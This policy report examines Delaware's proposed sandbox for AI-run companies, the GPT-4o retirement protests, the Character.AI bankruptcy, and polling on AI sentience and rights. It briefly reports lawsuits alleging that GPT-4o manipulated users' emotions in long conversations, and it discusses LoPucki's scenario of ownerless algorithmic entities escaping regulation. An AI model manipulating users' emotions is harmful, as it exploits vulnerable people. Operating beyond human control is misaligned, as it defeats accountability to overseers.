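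Parts of the draft look like permanent law. It gives AICs "perpetual duration", although every test must end within 24 months. It also requires the Secretary of State to cancel an AIC that has not paid its tax for three years, which could hardly happen before the Act expired. And it allows individuals to be members, although only organisations can enter the sandbox. Zeberkiewicz may have adapted these clauses from existing company law, but they would save work for a legislature that wanted to keep the AIC without the trial.

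Firms that act as registered agents would gain a protected market. A registered agent is a local business that receives legal papers on a company's behalf, and every AIC would need one. The draft allows only agents that already serve more than 50 companies of other kinds, so no new firm could start by specialising in AICs. This rule may be a sensible precaution against unreliable agents. It is also the sort of entry barrier that Stigler expected established businesses to seek, although there is no public evidence that registered agents asked for it.

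Delaware's lawyers would gain from disputes as well as from registrations. Every dispute over an AIC's transactions in the sandbox would have to go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, which has no juries. An out-of-state supplier that dealt with an AIC after receiving the disclosures would count as having agreed to this. Zeberkiewicz works at Richards, Layton & Finger, a Wilmington law firm that could expect some of the work. But his role is weak evidence of self-interest, because Delaware routinely relies on its own corporate lawyers to draft company law, and few other people know the subject as well.

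Norm Ai, which sells software that checks whether a business is complying with the law, has a more specific stake. The Innovation Attorney, a legal newsletter, put the company's value at $1.2 billion in June 2026. By Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez's own account, Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership working out how industry would take part in the AIC programme. The draft would require an agent to record each of its actions, and a company to show that it was following the law and staying within its stated purpose. Those duties would create demand for products like Norm Ai's. The draft names no supplier, so the benefit to Norm Ai would depend on rules that the committee has yet to write. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* pointed out that the official who would run the programme had promoted it together with the founder of a company that helped design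 it.

Nay was interested in the idea before the partnership. In 2023 he co-wrote an essay in *Science* arguing that several states have no clear legal bar to a company run entirely by an AI agent, according to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez. He may well believe that the AIC would make such companies safer. As with Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, public-spirited and commercial reasons can support the same rule, and Nay could have both.

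The best-known outside supporter is Mark Cuban, a billionaire investor. In April 2026 he posted on X that some US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, replied "On it!" and linked to the state's sandbox programme. Delaware was already working on the project before Cuban's post. According to BillTrack50 (2025), a website that tracks legislation, Meyer signed a resolution in July 2025 that told the state's AI Commission to design a sandbox for AI agents. The proposal that followed is much more restrictive than what Cuban asked for. It does not let anyone who wants to form a company do so, and its definition of cash covers money, currency and bank balances but does not mention stablecoins.

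The 2025 resolution called for a way to test new technologies, not for a new type of company. When the state announced the programme, its official news service described a testing ground for fields including healthcare, chemicals, financial services and corporate governance (Delaware News, 2025). Early on, Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that officials had "way more questions than any kind of answer", Government Technology reported. Within a year, the general testing programme had become a plan for AI-run companies with a liability shield. It isn't publicly known who first proposed that change.

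No large company or lobby is known to have asked for the AIC. The technology industry does lobby in Delaware when it sees a threat. In June 2026, the month the committee proposed the AIC, the Computer & Communications Industry Association testified against a state bill to regulate chatbots, warning that the bill's vague terms would increase the risk of lawsuits (CCIA, 2026). That testimony isn't evidence of the group's view of AICs, but it is consistent with developers' attempts to limit their liability directly in the lawsuits and chatbot bills.

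Large companies may also see little to gain from forming an AIC. The draft doesn't forbid owners from putting an AI agent in charge of an ordinary LLC, which Nay's 2023 essay suggested was already possible. An ordinary LLC doesn't need a committee's permission or a fixed minimum of capital, and it doesn't have to make disclosures to the companies it deals with. An AIC would offer regulatory exemptions and more certainty that courts would accept an AI manager, but these could matter more to a start-up with an unusual product than to a big developer with subsidiaries and many lawyers.

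### The case for putting agents on the register

Supporters argue that agents will do business whatever Delaware decides. Callahan told the committee in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to stock trading platforms. He said that when agents cause harm, nobody is clearly accountable, and ordinary people and the companies that deal with them bear the losses. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a registered company would make an agent's conduct traceable and give victims someone to sue. They warn that if the United States doesn't allow such companies, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

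The argument about traceability is convincing for agents whose owners nobody can identify. Registration would provide a name, an address, a record of the agent's actions and some capital to claim against. But people who want to stay hidden are unlikely to apply to a committee that asks about their criminal convictions and inspects their records. The applicants would mostly be businesses whose agents already act in their name, and a victim can try to sue such a business directly. If the business moved its agent into an AIC, the victim would gain the presumptions about knowledge and intent but could lose the claim against the richer owner. Whether the victim would be better off depends largely on the minimum capital.

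An earlier article on Technical.ly, a news site covering local technology industries, offered a different reassurance. It argued that an agent running an LLC would have an incentive to buy liability insurance and obey the law, because businesses usually require one another to be insured. This may well work for suppliers and customers, who can refuse to deal with an uninsured company, but people outside the transaction cannot set such conditions, and the draft permits insurance without requiring it.

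The warning about offshore companies is hard to test. Some businesses would avoid a strict regime, and the Marshall Islands passed a law in 2022 to attract organisations that run on blockchain software. But Nay's essay suggests that owners don't need to go abroad to set up an AI-run company, since several US states may already allow one. A voluntary sandbox would not stop people from using those ordinary companies, in Delaware or elsewhere.

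The most powerful critic so far has been James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House Oversight Committee. On 26 October 2026 he wrote to Meyer to ask for documents on the proposal, including any safety assessments and details of industry's involvement. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, his committee said it was investigating the potential for harm and a "lack of transparency". Comer also warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation to restrict what states do with AI.

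Meyer's office told the news site Ars Technica that it was reviewing the letter and has announced no further response. As of 19 November, no legislator had introduced the draft bill. Cyndie Romer, a state representative who sits on the subcommittee for the sandbox, expects the legislature to consider the bill in 2027. Comer will probably not be in charge by then, because Democrats won the House in November 2026 and will take over its committees in January. A Democratic chair may be less eager to investigate a Democratic governor, but Republicans are not the only ones concerned about owners escaping liability. If Delaware hands over the documents, they could show who asked for the shield.

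### Why states compete for companies

In the United States, a business can register in one state and operate in another. The law of the state where it registers generally governs its internal affairs, including when its owners are liable for its debts. States can therefore make money by offering their company law to businesses that operate entirely elsewhere, and Delaware has been the most successful at this for about a century.

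*Toward an Interest-Group Theory of Delaware Corporate Law* (Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, 1987) asked who within Delaware benefits from this. Macey and Miller argued that a company deciding where to register considers legal fees as well as taxes. Suppose registering in Delaware is worth $10,000 a year more to a company than registering anywhere else. The state could charge up to $10,000 in tax. But if its law is so unclear that the company expects to pay Delaware lawyers an extra $6,000, the state can charge only $4,000 before the company leaves. The $6,000 loss is spread across all the state's taxpayers, while the money goes to a small and well-organised group of lawyers. Macey and Miller concluded that Delaware's law would produce more litigation than either companies or taxpayers would choose.

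The AIC draft fits this account fairly well. It sends disputes to a Delaware court, and lawyers would have plenty to argue about, including undefined terms such as "sufficient capital" and the conflict between the shield and the duty to add money. The account is less useful for explaining why the draft is vague. A first attempt at a law for a new technology is bound to contain gaps, even if no one profits from them, and a committee might prefer flexible standards because it does not yet know what it will be regulating.

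*The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (Kahan and Kamar, 2002) found that no state except Delaware was making a serious effort to attract public companies, since most had little to gain from it. That has become less true. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in 2024, Musk urged companies to leave the state and moved Tesla's registration to Texas. *Proposed Changes to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2025), a law review article, describes other states as competing directly with Delaware for its companies. Delaware's legislature rewrote parts of its corporate law in 2025. *Del. Corporate Law Rework Has Roots In 2 Academic Papers* (Montgomery, 2025) reported that alarm about departing companies and shareholder lawsuits drove the change. Delaware depends on companies for a third of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to offer them something new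 before another state does.

### How earlier company forms spread

The LLC shows that one determined sponsor can get a new type of company into law. Susan Pace Hamill (1998), in *The Origins Behind the Limited Liability Company*, traced it to Hamilton Brothers Oil, which had used a similar type of business in Panama. The Panamanian version shielded its owners from liability, and US tax law treated it as a partnership, so it paid no corporate income tax. Hamilton Brothers wanted the same combination in the US. Its advisers drafted a bill and took it first to Alaska, where it failed, and then to Wyoming, which passed it in 1977 with little debate.

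Almost no other state followed for a decade. Florida passed a law in 1982, but businesses avoided it because they did not know whether the federal tax authority would treat an LLC as a partnership. In 1988 the tax authority ruled that Wyoming's LLC qualified as one. Other states then passed LLC laws, including Delaware in 1992, and within about eight years of the ruling every state had one.

The AIC may therefore succeed even without a large lobby behind it. One company and a willing legislature were enough to create the LLC. But LLCs became widespread only after a federal decision removed the main uncertainty, and a federal decision could have the opposite effect on AICs. If one state refuses to register AI-run companies, their owners can register them in another, but a federal law of the kind Comer threatened would apply in every state.

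As the LLC spread, it also lost many of its original limits. Wyoming's first law capped an LLC's life at 30 years, and early laws commonly required at least two members and made the company dissolve when one left. These rules helped LLCs qualify as partnerships for tax purposes. When the federal government let LLCs choose their tax treatment from 1997, states dropped most of the restrictions. An AIC's capital requirement and its need for a member are different, because they protect outsiders. Removing them would benefit the company's owners and hurt people who have no say in where it registers.

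Laws for blockchain companies have spread more slowly than LLC laws did in the early 1990s, perhaps because they offered ordinary businesses nothing as valuable as the LLC's tax treatment. In 2021 Wyoming let a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that makes decisions and holds money through blockchain software, register as an LLC. The company could leave its management to an algorithm, as long as people could still update the software. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2022 and Utah in 2023. Quinn notes that Delaware's proposal goes further by expressly allowing an AI agent to be the manager. Whether other states copy it will probably depend on how many businesses want what it offers, which nobody yet knows.

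Lynn LoPucki predicted in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that this competition would become dangerous. The law professor Shawn Bayern had shown in 2014 how to put software in sole control of an LLC. A human forms the company, signs an agreement that requires it to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraws, leaving an LLC with no members. LoPucki argued that governments would be unable to stop such companies, because states often do not know who controls the companies they register, and a company can avoid one state's rules by moving to another. He expected companies without human controllers to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is a particular advantage.

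Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez also think that a ban would fail because the activity would move elsewhere, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that AI-run companies should be registered and supervised. Their draft prevents anyone from using Bayern's method with an AIC, because an AIC without a member would have to dissolve. One AIC also cannot own another, so an owner could not hide behind a chain of them. In these respects Delaware is proposing tighter control than LoPucki expected of a state that sells registrations, though anyone who wants less control can still use an ordinary LLC.

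The rule that every AIC needs a member also separates level 1 from level 3, at which a system holds property for itself. Delaware has no financial reason to remove the rule, because an AIC pays $1,000 whether or not its agent has rights. Level 2 protections could cost the state money, since owners would hesitate to form a company whose manager they could not delete. A smaller state with few registrations to lose might offer a company that needs no owner. Most businesses would not want one, because they would be giving away their profits. That state's customers might include criminals, as LoPucki feared, and people who wanted an AI system to keep running after they died, with its own money to pay for computing power.

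## What do people attached to companion systems ask for?

People who are attached to a chatbot have mostly asked the company behind it to keep it running, stop changing it and explain the company's decisions. A company could do all of that while the chatbot stayed at level 0, with no legal status. Some users also want AI systems protected for the systems' own sake, but these users appear to be a minority even among committed protesters. The formal demands of the largest protest so far include neither marriage nor personhood.

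### How many people are attached?

Many more people use chatbots for comfort or company than depend on them. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that only 4% used them for companionship, compared with 25% for fun or entertainment. That 4% would be roughly 11 million of the country's 270 million or so adults. Among adults under 30, one in five used chatbots for emotional support, twice the overall share, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026) reports Pew's finding that 12% of US teenagers used chatbots for emotional support and 16% for casual conversation.

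Elon University used a looser definition and got a much larger number, classing 27% of the people it surveyed as companion users. Shimabukuro (2026), in an article written with the help of an AI system, points out that the survey's definition included people who used a chatbot to entertain themselves. Someone who had asked for a funny poem could therefore have counted.

These surveys measure use, and a person can use a companion system without caring much whether it disappears. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With some 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The estimate comes from the company's own analysis of conversations, so it may miss people whose attachment doesn't show in what they type.

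### What users did when companies changed a system

In 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play from it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reviews research finding that many users felt grief and betrayal, and that some described the change as their companion's death. In March the company restored the older version for people who had joined before February. This was an easy way to satisfy the users with the most reason to protest while keeping the new policy for everyone who joined later.

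The largest protest was over GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024 for general use rather than as a companion. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, users objected on social media under the hashtag #keep4o. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) wrote, "I cried all morning," and then asked to be able to choose the earlier model again. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers in less than 24 hours, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026).

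That was the movement's only victory, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). In September users noticed that ChatGPT was switching emotional conversations to a different model even when they had chosen GPT-4o. OpenAI confirmed this and called the switching a safety measure. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that newer models now offered the warmth people had liked, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

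Protesters disputed OpenAI's figure of 0.1%. The petition *Save GPT-4o* objected that ChatGPT had been automatically moving users to newer models for months. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) added that most of the roughly 800 million users paid nothing and could not choose GPT-4o. The figure could still be correct, but 0.1% of 800 million is 800,000 people, and if one user in 20 paid, those 800,000 would have made up 2% of paying customers.

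The press release called for continued access to GPT-4o, an apology, and the public release of the model's weights, the trained numbers others would need to run it. It also called for the Federal Trade Commission and a Senate committee to investigate OpenAI for deceiving consumers, and for users to cancel their subscriptions en masse on the day of the retirement. Users also sent handwritten letters to the company's offices in San Francisco. In May the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI a case file that proposed an extra subscription for GPT-4o, with a daily limit on use to control costs. The file cited a survey of 645 people, prepared for the justice departments of California and Delaware, in which 75% of users said their human relationships had improved while they had stable access to the model. People who loved GPT-4o had the most reason to answer, so the survey cannot show how the model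 affected users in general.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on schedule. If all 800,000 daily users had been paying $20 a month and had cancelled, the company would have lost $192 million a year, but the number who did cancel is not publicly known. OpenAI also had reasons to retire the model that it did not mention in its announcement. Plaintiffs in seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions during long conversations.

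The protest has continued on a smaller scale. The main petition had 21,900 signatures in February and 23,930 by 11 October. At the end of February, just over 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters, bringing several hundred paper cranes. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 observed that the movement's demands had shrunk over the year and that OpenAI had not replied. Some users had built their own versions of the model before its retirement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Software developers can still reach it through OpenAI's paid interface, but only until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

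### Which demands were common?

The most detailed count comes from Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, who collected 61,846 #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and found that 27,560 contained at least one explicit demand. The shares below add up to more than 100% because a post could contain several demands.

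| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 46% | Notice, an explanation or an apology from OpenAI |
| Continued access | 42% | Keeping GPT-4o available, perhaps for a fee |
| No interference with the model's behaviour | 21% | An end to hidden switching and excessive warnings |
| User choice | 20% | A right to refuse a replacement |
| An end to stigma | 13% | More respectful treatment of users |
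| Rights and welfare of people, users or AI systems | 12% | For AI systems, level 2 or higher |
| Fair replacement | 12% | Reasonable notice and an adequate substitute |
| Long-term preservation | 4% | Exportable chats, or public release of the weights |
| Compensation | 1% | Refunds or credits |

Only the rights and welfare category could include demands for legal status, and it also covers the rights of human beings. It contains 3,371 posts, or 6% of those clear enough to classify, so demands for AI personhood must be less common than that unless the sorting missed many of them. Data portability and open release share a category, so each accounts for at most 4%. Marriage had no category of its own, although some exclusion bills would forbid it.

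Wu's figures are rough. Nobody has yet tested how reliably the language model identified demands, although a check of 200 posts found moderate to good agreement on the reasons users gave. An earlier analysis of what appear to be the same posts, reported in the community's May case file, found 4,951 that gave a trusted relationship as a reason to keep GPT-4o, whereas Wu found 8,403. The share of posts with a stated reason was almost the same, at 36% and 37%, so the proportions may be more dependable than the totals. The figures describe people who posted under a protest hashtag, about ten times each on average, and not users in general.

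Even these people had practical motives as well as attachment. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days of the protest, and two researchers coded them by hand. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it as a tool, for instance in a creative business. Some did both, and most fitted none of the study's categories.

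Lai also found that protesters who felt coerced were more likely to write about rights. Among 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% also made claims about rights, consent or choice, compared with 15% of the posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The 52% represents only 16 posts. Lai compared the wording of posts by people who were already protesting, so the study cannot show whether taking away users' choice makes them more likely to join a protest. The movement nevertheless cited it in a press release as proof that they become twice as likely to do so.

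The petitions usually invoked the rights of users. In February 2026 Damore (2026), in *1,444 — Threshold Crossed*, described the retirement of GPT-4o as "documented harm to a protected class", meaning neurodivergent users, such as autistic people. Another petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, based its case on what customers had paid for. In November 2026 *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) again asked for access and choice when OpenAI announced it would retire a voice feature.

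Protesters often wrote about GPT-4o as if it were alive. The title of Lai's study is one user's plea not to "kill" it, and another user mourned a companion called Rui who could not exist on any other model. People who feel this way may be open to level 2 protections. As a fallback, the July coalition asked OpenAI to promise not to delete GPT-4o, and such a promise would protect the model much as a mild level 2 law would. But someone can want that promise only because they hope to use the model again. If OpenAI published the weights, that person would have no further reason to support a law against deletion.

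### When the company itself fails

Users of Character.AI faced losing the entire service when its owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, but would otherwise shut it down. In the meantime, they could export their data or delete their accounts.

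Public officials, rather than users, led the dispute that followed. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official, 39 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to bring in a privacy ombudsman, who would say whether the company could sell users' data and under what conditions. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it. The draft sale contract also left out all nine conditions the states had set for handling user data, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (State of Delaware News, 2026) reports that Delaware joined other states in asking for protections for children.

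On 2 December Character.ai chose a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) describes a deal in which adults would keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but the accounts of under-18s would not transfer. State regulators were still objecting, and the court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

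The sale covers 21 million user accounts. At $2 per account, users would have raised $42 million, enough to outbid the buyer and run the platform themselves. Many accounts are probably idle, and organising such a bid within two months would have been very hard. Each user could also expect someone else to rescue the platform, which is how Olson explained why large groups fail to act. The company named two successful bidders and a backup, and none was a users' group.

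Officials who act on users' behalf may not want what attached users want. An ombudsman would have looked for ways to limit the transfer of private conversations, but an adult with a long-standing companion may want the buyer to receive all of them, because the character might seem like a stranger without its history.

### Why strong feelings have led to little politics

Attached users already meet online, so nobody has to pay to gather them, and some care enough to work for free. Olson thought large groups lack these advantages. The #keep4o posts appeared in 38 languages and had 58 million views. Volunteers collected more than 1,300 testimonials, ran their own surveys and wrote guides to filing consumer complaints in Europe.

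Even if all 23,930 people who signed the main petition lived in the United States, there would be only about 55 in each congressional district. Few posts explicitly asked the government to act. Wu put calls for legal or regulatory action in a leftover category unless they fitted another heading, and that category held only 1.4% of the posts that made a demand. The true share could be higher, because some of the demands for accountability may have been meant for regulators.

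Complaining to the company makes sense because a company can act much faster than a legislature. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a day in 2025, whereas a law on retiring models would probably have come too late to save it. Some companies also make concessions before anyone forces them to. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model it had released to the public for as long as the company exists, and it kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it. The #Keep4o Community's case file cites Anthropic as an example for OpenAI to follow. Users have less reason to ask for a law as companies respond like this more often.

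Dissatisfied users can also leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and distinguished it from "voice", when customers stay and complain. After an app called Soulmate shut down, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services. Lai found few accounts of users doing this in the GPT-4o protest and suggests that many saw their companion as inseparable from the model. Users with weaker ties probably move to a newer model and stop protesting, which leaves a smaller but more determined group.

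Stigma discourages people from protesting in public. Writing to a legislator about a chatbot means telling a stranger about an attachment that many people find unhealthy or ridiculous. In June 2026, 39% of US adults thought chatbots hurt people who used them for loneliness more than they helped, and 19% thought the opposite, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote of GPT-4o, "I hope it dies soon." The insults can also draw users together, and 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to the insults.

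The movement has responded by describing GPT-4o as an aid for disabled people. In its case file, it argues that the retirement affects them unequally in a way that US disability law covers. Whether or not a court would agree, this argument is more likely to persuade politicians than one about a chatbot's feelings, because disabled people already have legal rights and organisations to defend them. It also takes the movement further from arguing for legal status for AI systems, since the rights belong to the user.

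### Where users and companies agree

Users and companies are opponents when a company retires a model, changes its behaviour or restricts access by age. OpenAI promised an adult version of ChatGPT, including erotic content, for December 2025, and protesters complained when it did not arrive. By the end of January, OpenAI was still "making progress" on it and had started estimating which users were under 18. The Character.AI sale would cut off younger users, including those attached to their companions.

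Companies and attached users have more in common when the restrictions come from the state. OpenAI says it wants to treat "adults like adults", and many protesters want the same. If a law banned romantic chatbots, companies would lose customers and users would lose their companions. Character Technologies has already relied on its users' right to receive what chatbots write, and the technology industry has lobbied against Delaware's chatbot bill. There is no public sign that an organised group of attached users helped with either effort.

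Attached users and AI companies could also share an interest in limiting lawsuits. In court, bereaved families blamed the same warmth that users loved in GPT-4o, so a company facing fewer lawsuits would have less reason to make its chatbots colder. Attached users might therefore gain from a liability shield, though they have not asked for one. But accountability was the most common demand in Wu's data. Many of these users believe OpenAI broke its promises to them, and they may be reluctant to support a law that makes AI companies harder to sue.

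## Does belief in AI minds turn into public support for AI rights?

Belief in AI minds turns only partly into public support for AI rights. People asked to assume that an AI system has feelings are more willing to protect it, but most would still refuse it legal rights. In the United States, the share of people who think a present-day system is sentient has barely changed since 2021, while support for protecting such systems has fallen. The history of animal law suggests that affection for AI companions could still lead to legislation, but mainly to laws that help owners and leave the companions as property.

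### How many people think AI systems can feel?

The longest series of polls is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS). The Sentience Institute, a think tank that wants people to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings, has asked five separate samples of US adults the same questions since 2021. Its *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) gives the results for 1,344 people in November 2026. About 17% thought some existing AI systems were sentient, compared with 18% in 2021, a difference within the margin of error of about three points.

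Many people are unsure. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis reported in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (2026) that 17% also answered yes in the late 2024 survey, but 45% answered no and 38% were unsure. When asked whether a sentient AI system was possible, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were unsure. This much uncertainty doesn't fit very well with Caplan's theory of voters, which predicts firm opinions based on little evidence.

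Survey results depend on how the question is asked. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 for probabilities. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things from a viewpoint of one's own. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had it, 30% that one would by 2034 and 60% by 2100. The researchers' medians were 1%, 25% and 70%. Only 6% of the researchers who received an invitation took part, but the invitation did not reveal the topic beyond AI, so a special interest in machine consciousness probably did not draw them in.

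Colombatto and Fleming, in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), used a scale instead of a direct question. About two-thirds of their 300 US participants rated ChatGPT above the minimum for having experiences. This is compatible with the 17% in AIMS, because someone who sees a 5% chance that ChatGPT has experiences could rate it above the minimum and still answer "no" or "not sure" when asked directly.

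### Where support runs out

All the proposals in the table below asked respondents to assume that the AI system was sentient or had subjective experience. The 2026 figures come from AIMS and the 2024 figures from Dreksler and colleagues. The 2021 figure comes from *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021), which surveyed 1,061 US adults.

| What the system would get | Closest level | In favour | Year |
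|---|---|---|---|
| Respectful treatment | None, since this is a moral view | 64% | 2026 |
| Care and protection like a pet's | 2 | 55% | 2024 |
| Welfare standards | 2 | 51% | 2026 |
| Legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 2 | 48% | 2024 |
| Some civil and political rights, such as voting | 4 | 36% | 2024 |
| Freedom to act without others' control | 3 | 33% | 2024 |
| Legal personhood in at least some cases | 3 | About a third | 2021 |
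| Legal rights | 3 | 31% | 2026 |

About half of Americans would accept level 2 protections for a sentient system, but only about a third would go further. The last four rows differ too little to rank, especially since they come from different surveys and years. Martínez and Winter also asked about eight other groups, including companies, animals and people not yet born, and support for personhood was lowest for sentient AI.

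People supported duties for AI much more than rights. In the 2024 survey, 77% agreed that a system with subjective experience should answer for its actions, and 85% in AIMS 2026 wanted AI to be subservient to humans. The pollsters did not ask about a company like Delaware's AIC, but these views seem closer to an arrangement in which a system answers for harm while its owner keeps control than to one in which the system owns property or votes.

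Opponents of political rights also felt more strongly than supporters. One in three people strongly disagreed with giving such a system civil and political rights, while 12% strongly agreed. For legal protection from mistreatment, 28% were strongly in favour and 18% strongly against. A politician who proposed political rights (level 4) would therefore face about three strong opponents for every strong supporter, whereas one who proposed protection from mistreatment (level 2) could have more strong supporters than strong opponents.

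Support has been falling. Since 2021, the share of the AIMS sample agreeing that sentient AIs deserve respect has dropped 11 points from 75%, and the share backing welfare standards has dropped 8 points from 59%. *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (Gault, 2026) reports that the share who would include sentient AIs in the "moral circle" fell from 48% in the Sentience Institute's first survey to 37% in 2026. Support for legal rights fell from 38% in 2023 to 31% in 2026. The institute would presumably have preferred the opposite result, which makes the decline more credible.

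A loss of belief in AI minds cannot easily explain the fall in support for treating AI respectfully. People attributed more feelings to AI in 2023 than in 2021, and by 2026 the figure had returned to its 2021 level, yet support was well below where it started. Fear may explain more. Gault reports that the share of people who thought sentient AIs would harm people rose from 69% in 2021 to more than 82% in 2026. But two trends over the same five years don't prove that fear reduced support, and people also had other reasons to object to AI, such as job losses, data centres and low-quality AI content.

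### How much the wording matters

Measured support for banning sentient AI can vary widely with the question asked. In late 2024, 57% of an AIMS sample supported "a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs". Six months earlier, only 31% of respondents to a survey by Dreksler and colleagues agreed that governments should ban AI systems with subjective experience. Both samples came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

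Part of the gap comes from how the researchers counted responses. AIMS leaves out people who choose "no opinion". Dreksler and colleagues counted the 7% who did not know and also offered a neutral answer, which 21% chose. Excluding both groups raises support for a ban from 31% to 43%. The remaining 14 points may reflect the wording, since "sentience" suggests pleasure and pain more directly than "subjective experience" does.

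The results also depend on the sample. Pauketat and colleagues gave the AIMS questions to 1,510 people on Prolific and to 1,099 people in a more representative national sample. The Prolific group showed less support for the ban (57% versus 66%) and less moral concern for AI, so the 2024 figures in the table may understate sympathy for AI systems.

Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, describe a more direct test of persuasion. Researchers showed people examples of legal persons that are not human, such as companies and, in some countries, parts of nature. This changed the minds of 16.6% of those who had opposed legal personhood for AI. If the same information reached everyone in AIMS who does not support legal rights for AI, and one in six changed sides, support would rise from 31% to about 42%. That is still short of a majority, and opponents would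 have examples of their own. Fernandez and colleagues also warn about polls on unfamiliar policies, noting that researchers failed to replicate an earlier Sentience Institute survey about factory farming.

### From using a chatbot to supporting its rights

Many expect that people will use chatbots, grow attached to them, come to see a mind in them and then demand rights for them. No published study appears to have followed the same people through all these steps, and the quality of the evidence varies from step to step.

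The evidence that using chatbots makes people attached to them is mainly correlational. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week experiment by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which randomly assigned 981 people a text or voice chatbot and a type of conversation. People who used the chatbot more each day ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. Those assigned personal conversations tended to end the study slightly less dependent than those assigned open-ended ones.

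There is some evidence that wanting company leads people to see a mind in a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. People who wanted social connection more tended to attribute more human qualities to the chatbot. But the researchers could not assign that desire at random, and they found that the chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social lives. Colombatto and Fleming likewise found that frequent users of ChatGPT attributed more experience to it, but this may be because people who already suspect that a chatbot has feelings enjoy talking to it more.

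National trends count against any simple version of these two steps. AI use has grown enormously since 2023, yet AIMS respondents now feel less socially connected to AI and attribute fewer feelings to it. The two 2024 samples show a similar pattern. In the Prolific sample, 64% of people had talked with an AI system, compared with 29% of the national sample, but fewer of them thought that sentient AIs already existed (11% against 17%). Within those samples, however, people who read or watched more about AI showed more moral concern for it. Heavy use may deepen attachment in a minority, while ordinary use may convince most people that a chatbot is a tool.

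The last step, from perceived mind to moral concern, has the best experimental support. Ladak and colleagues, in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (2024), showed 1,163 people descriptions of AI systems that varied in 11 features. Every feature made people judge it more wrong to harm the system. The features with the largest effects included a human-like body and social qualities such as expressing emotion, recognising it in others and cooperating. However, people can think it is wrong to harm an AI system without wanting it to own property. Reviewing earlier work, Martínez and Winter noted that describing an AI system as able to feel raised moral concern, but that the effect on support for legal protection was unclear.

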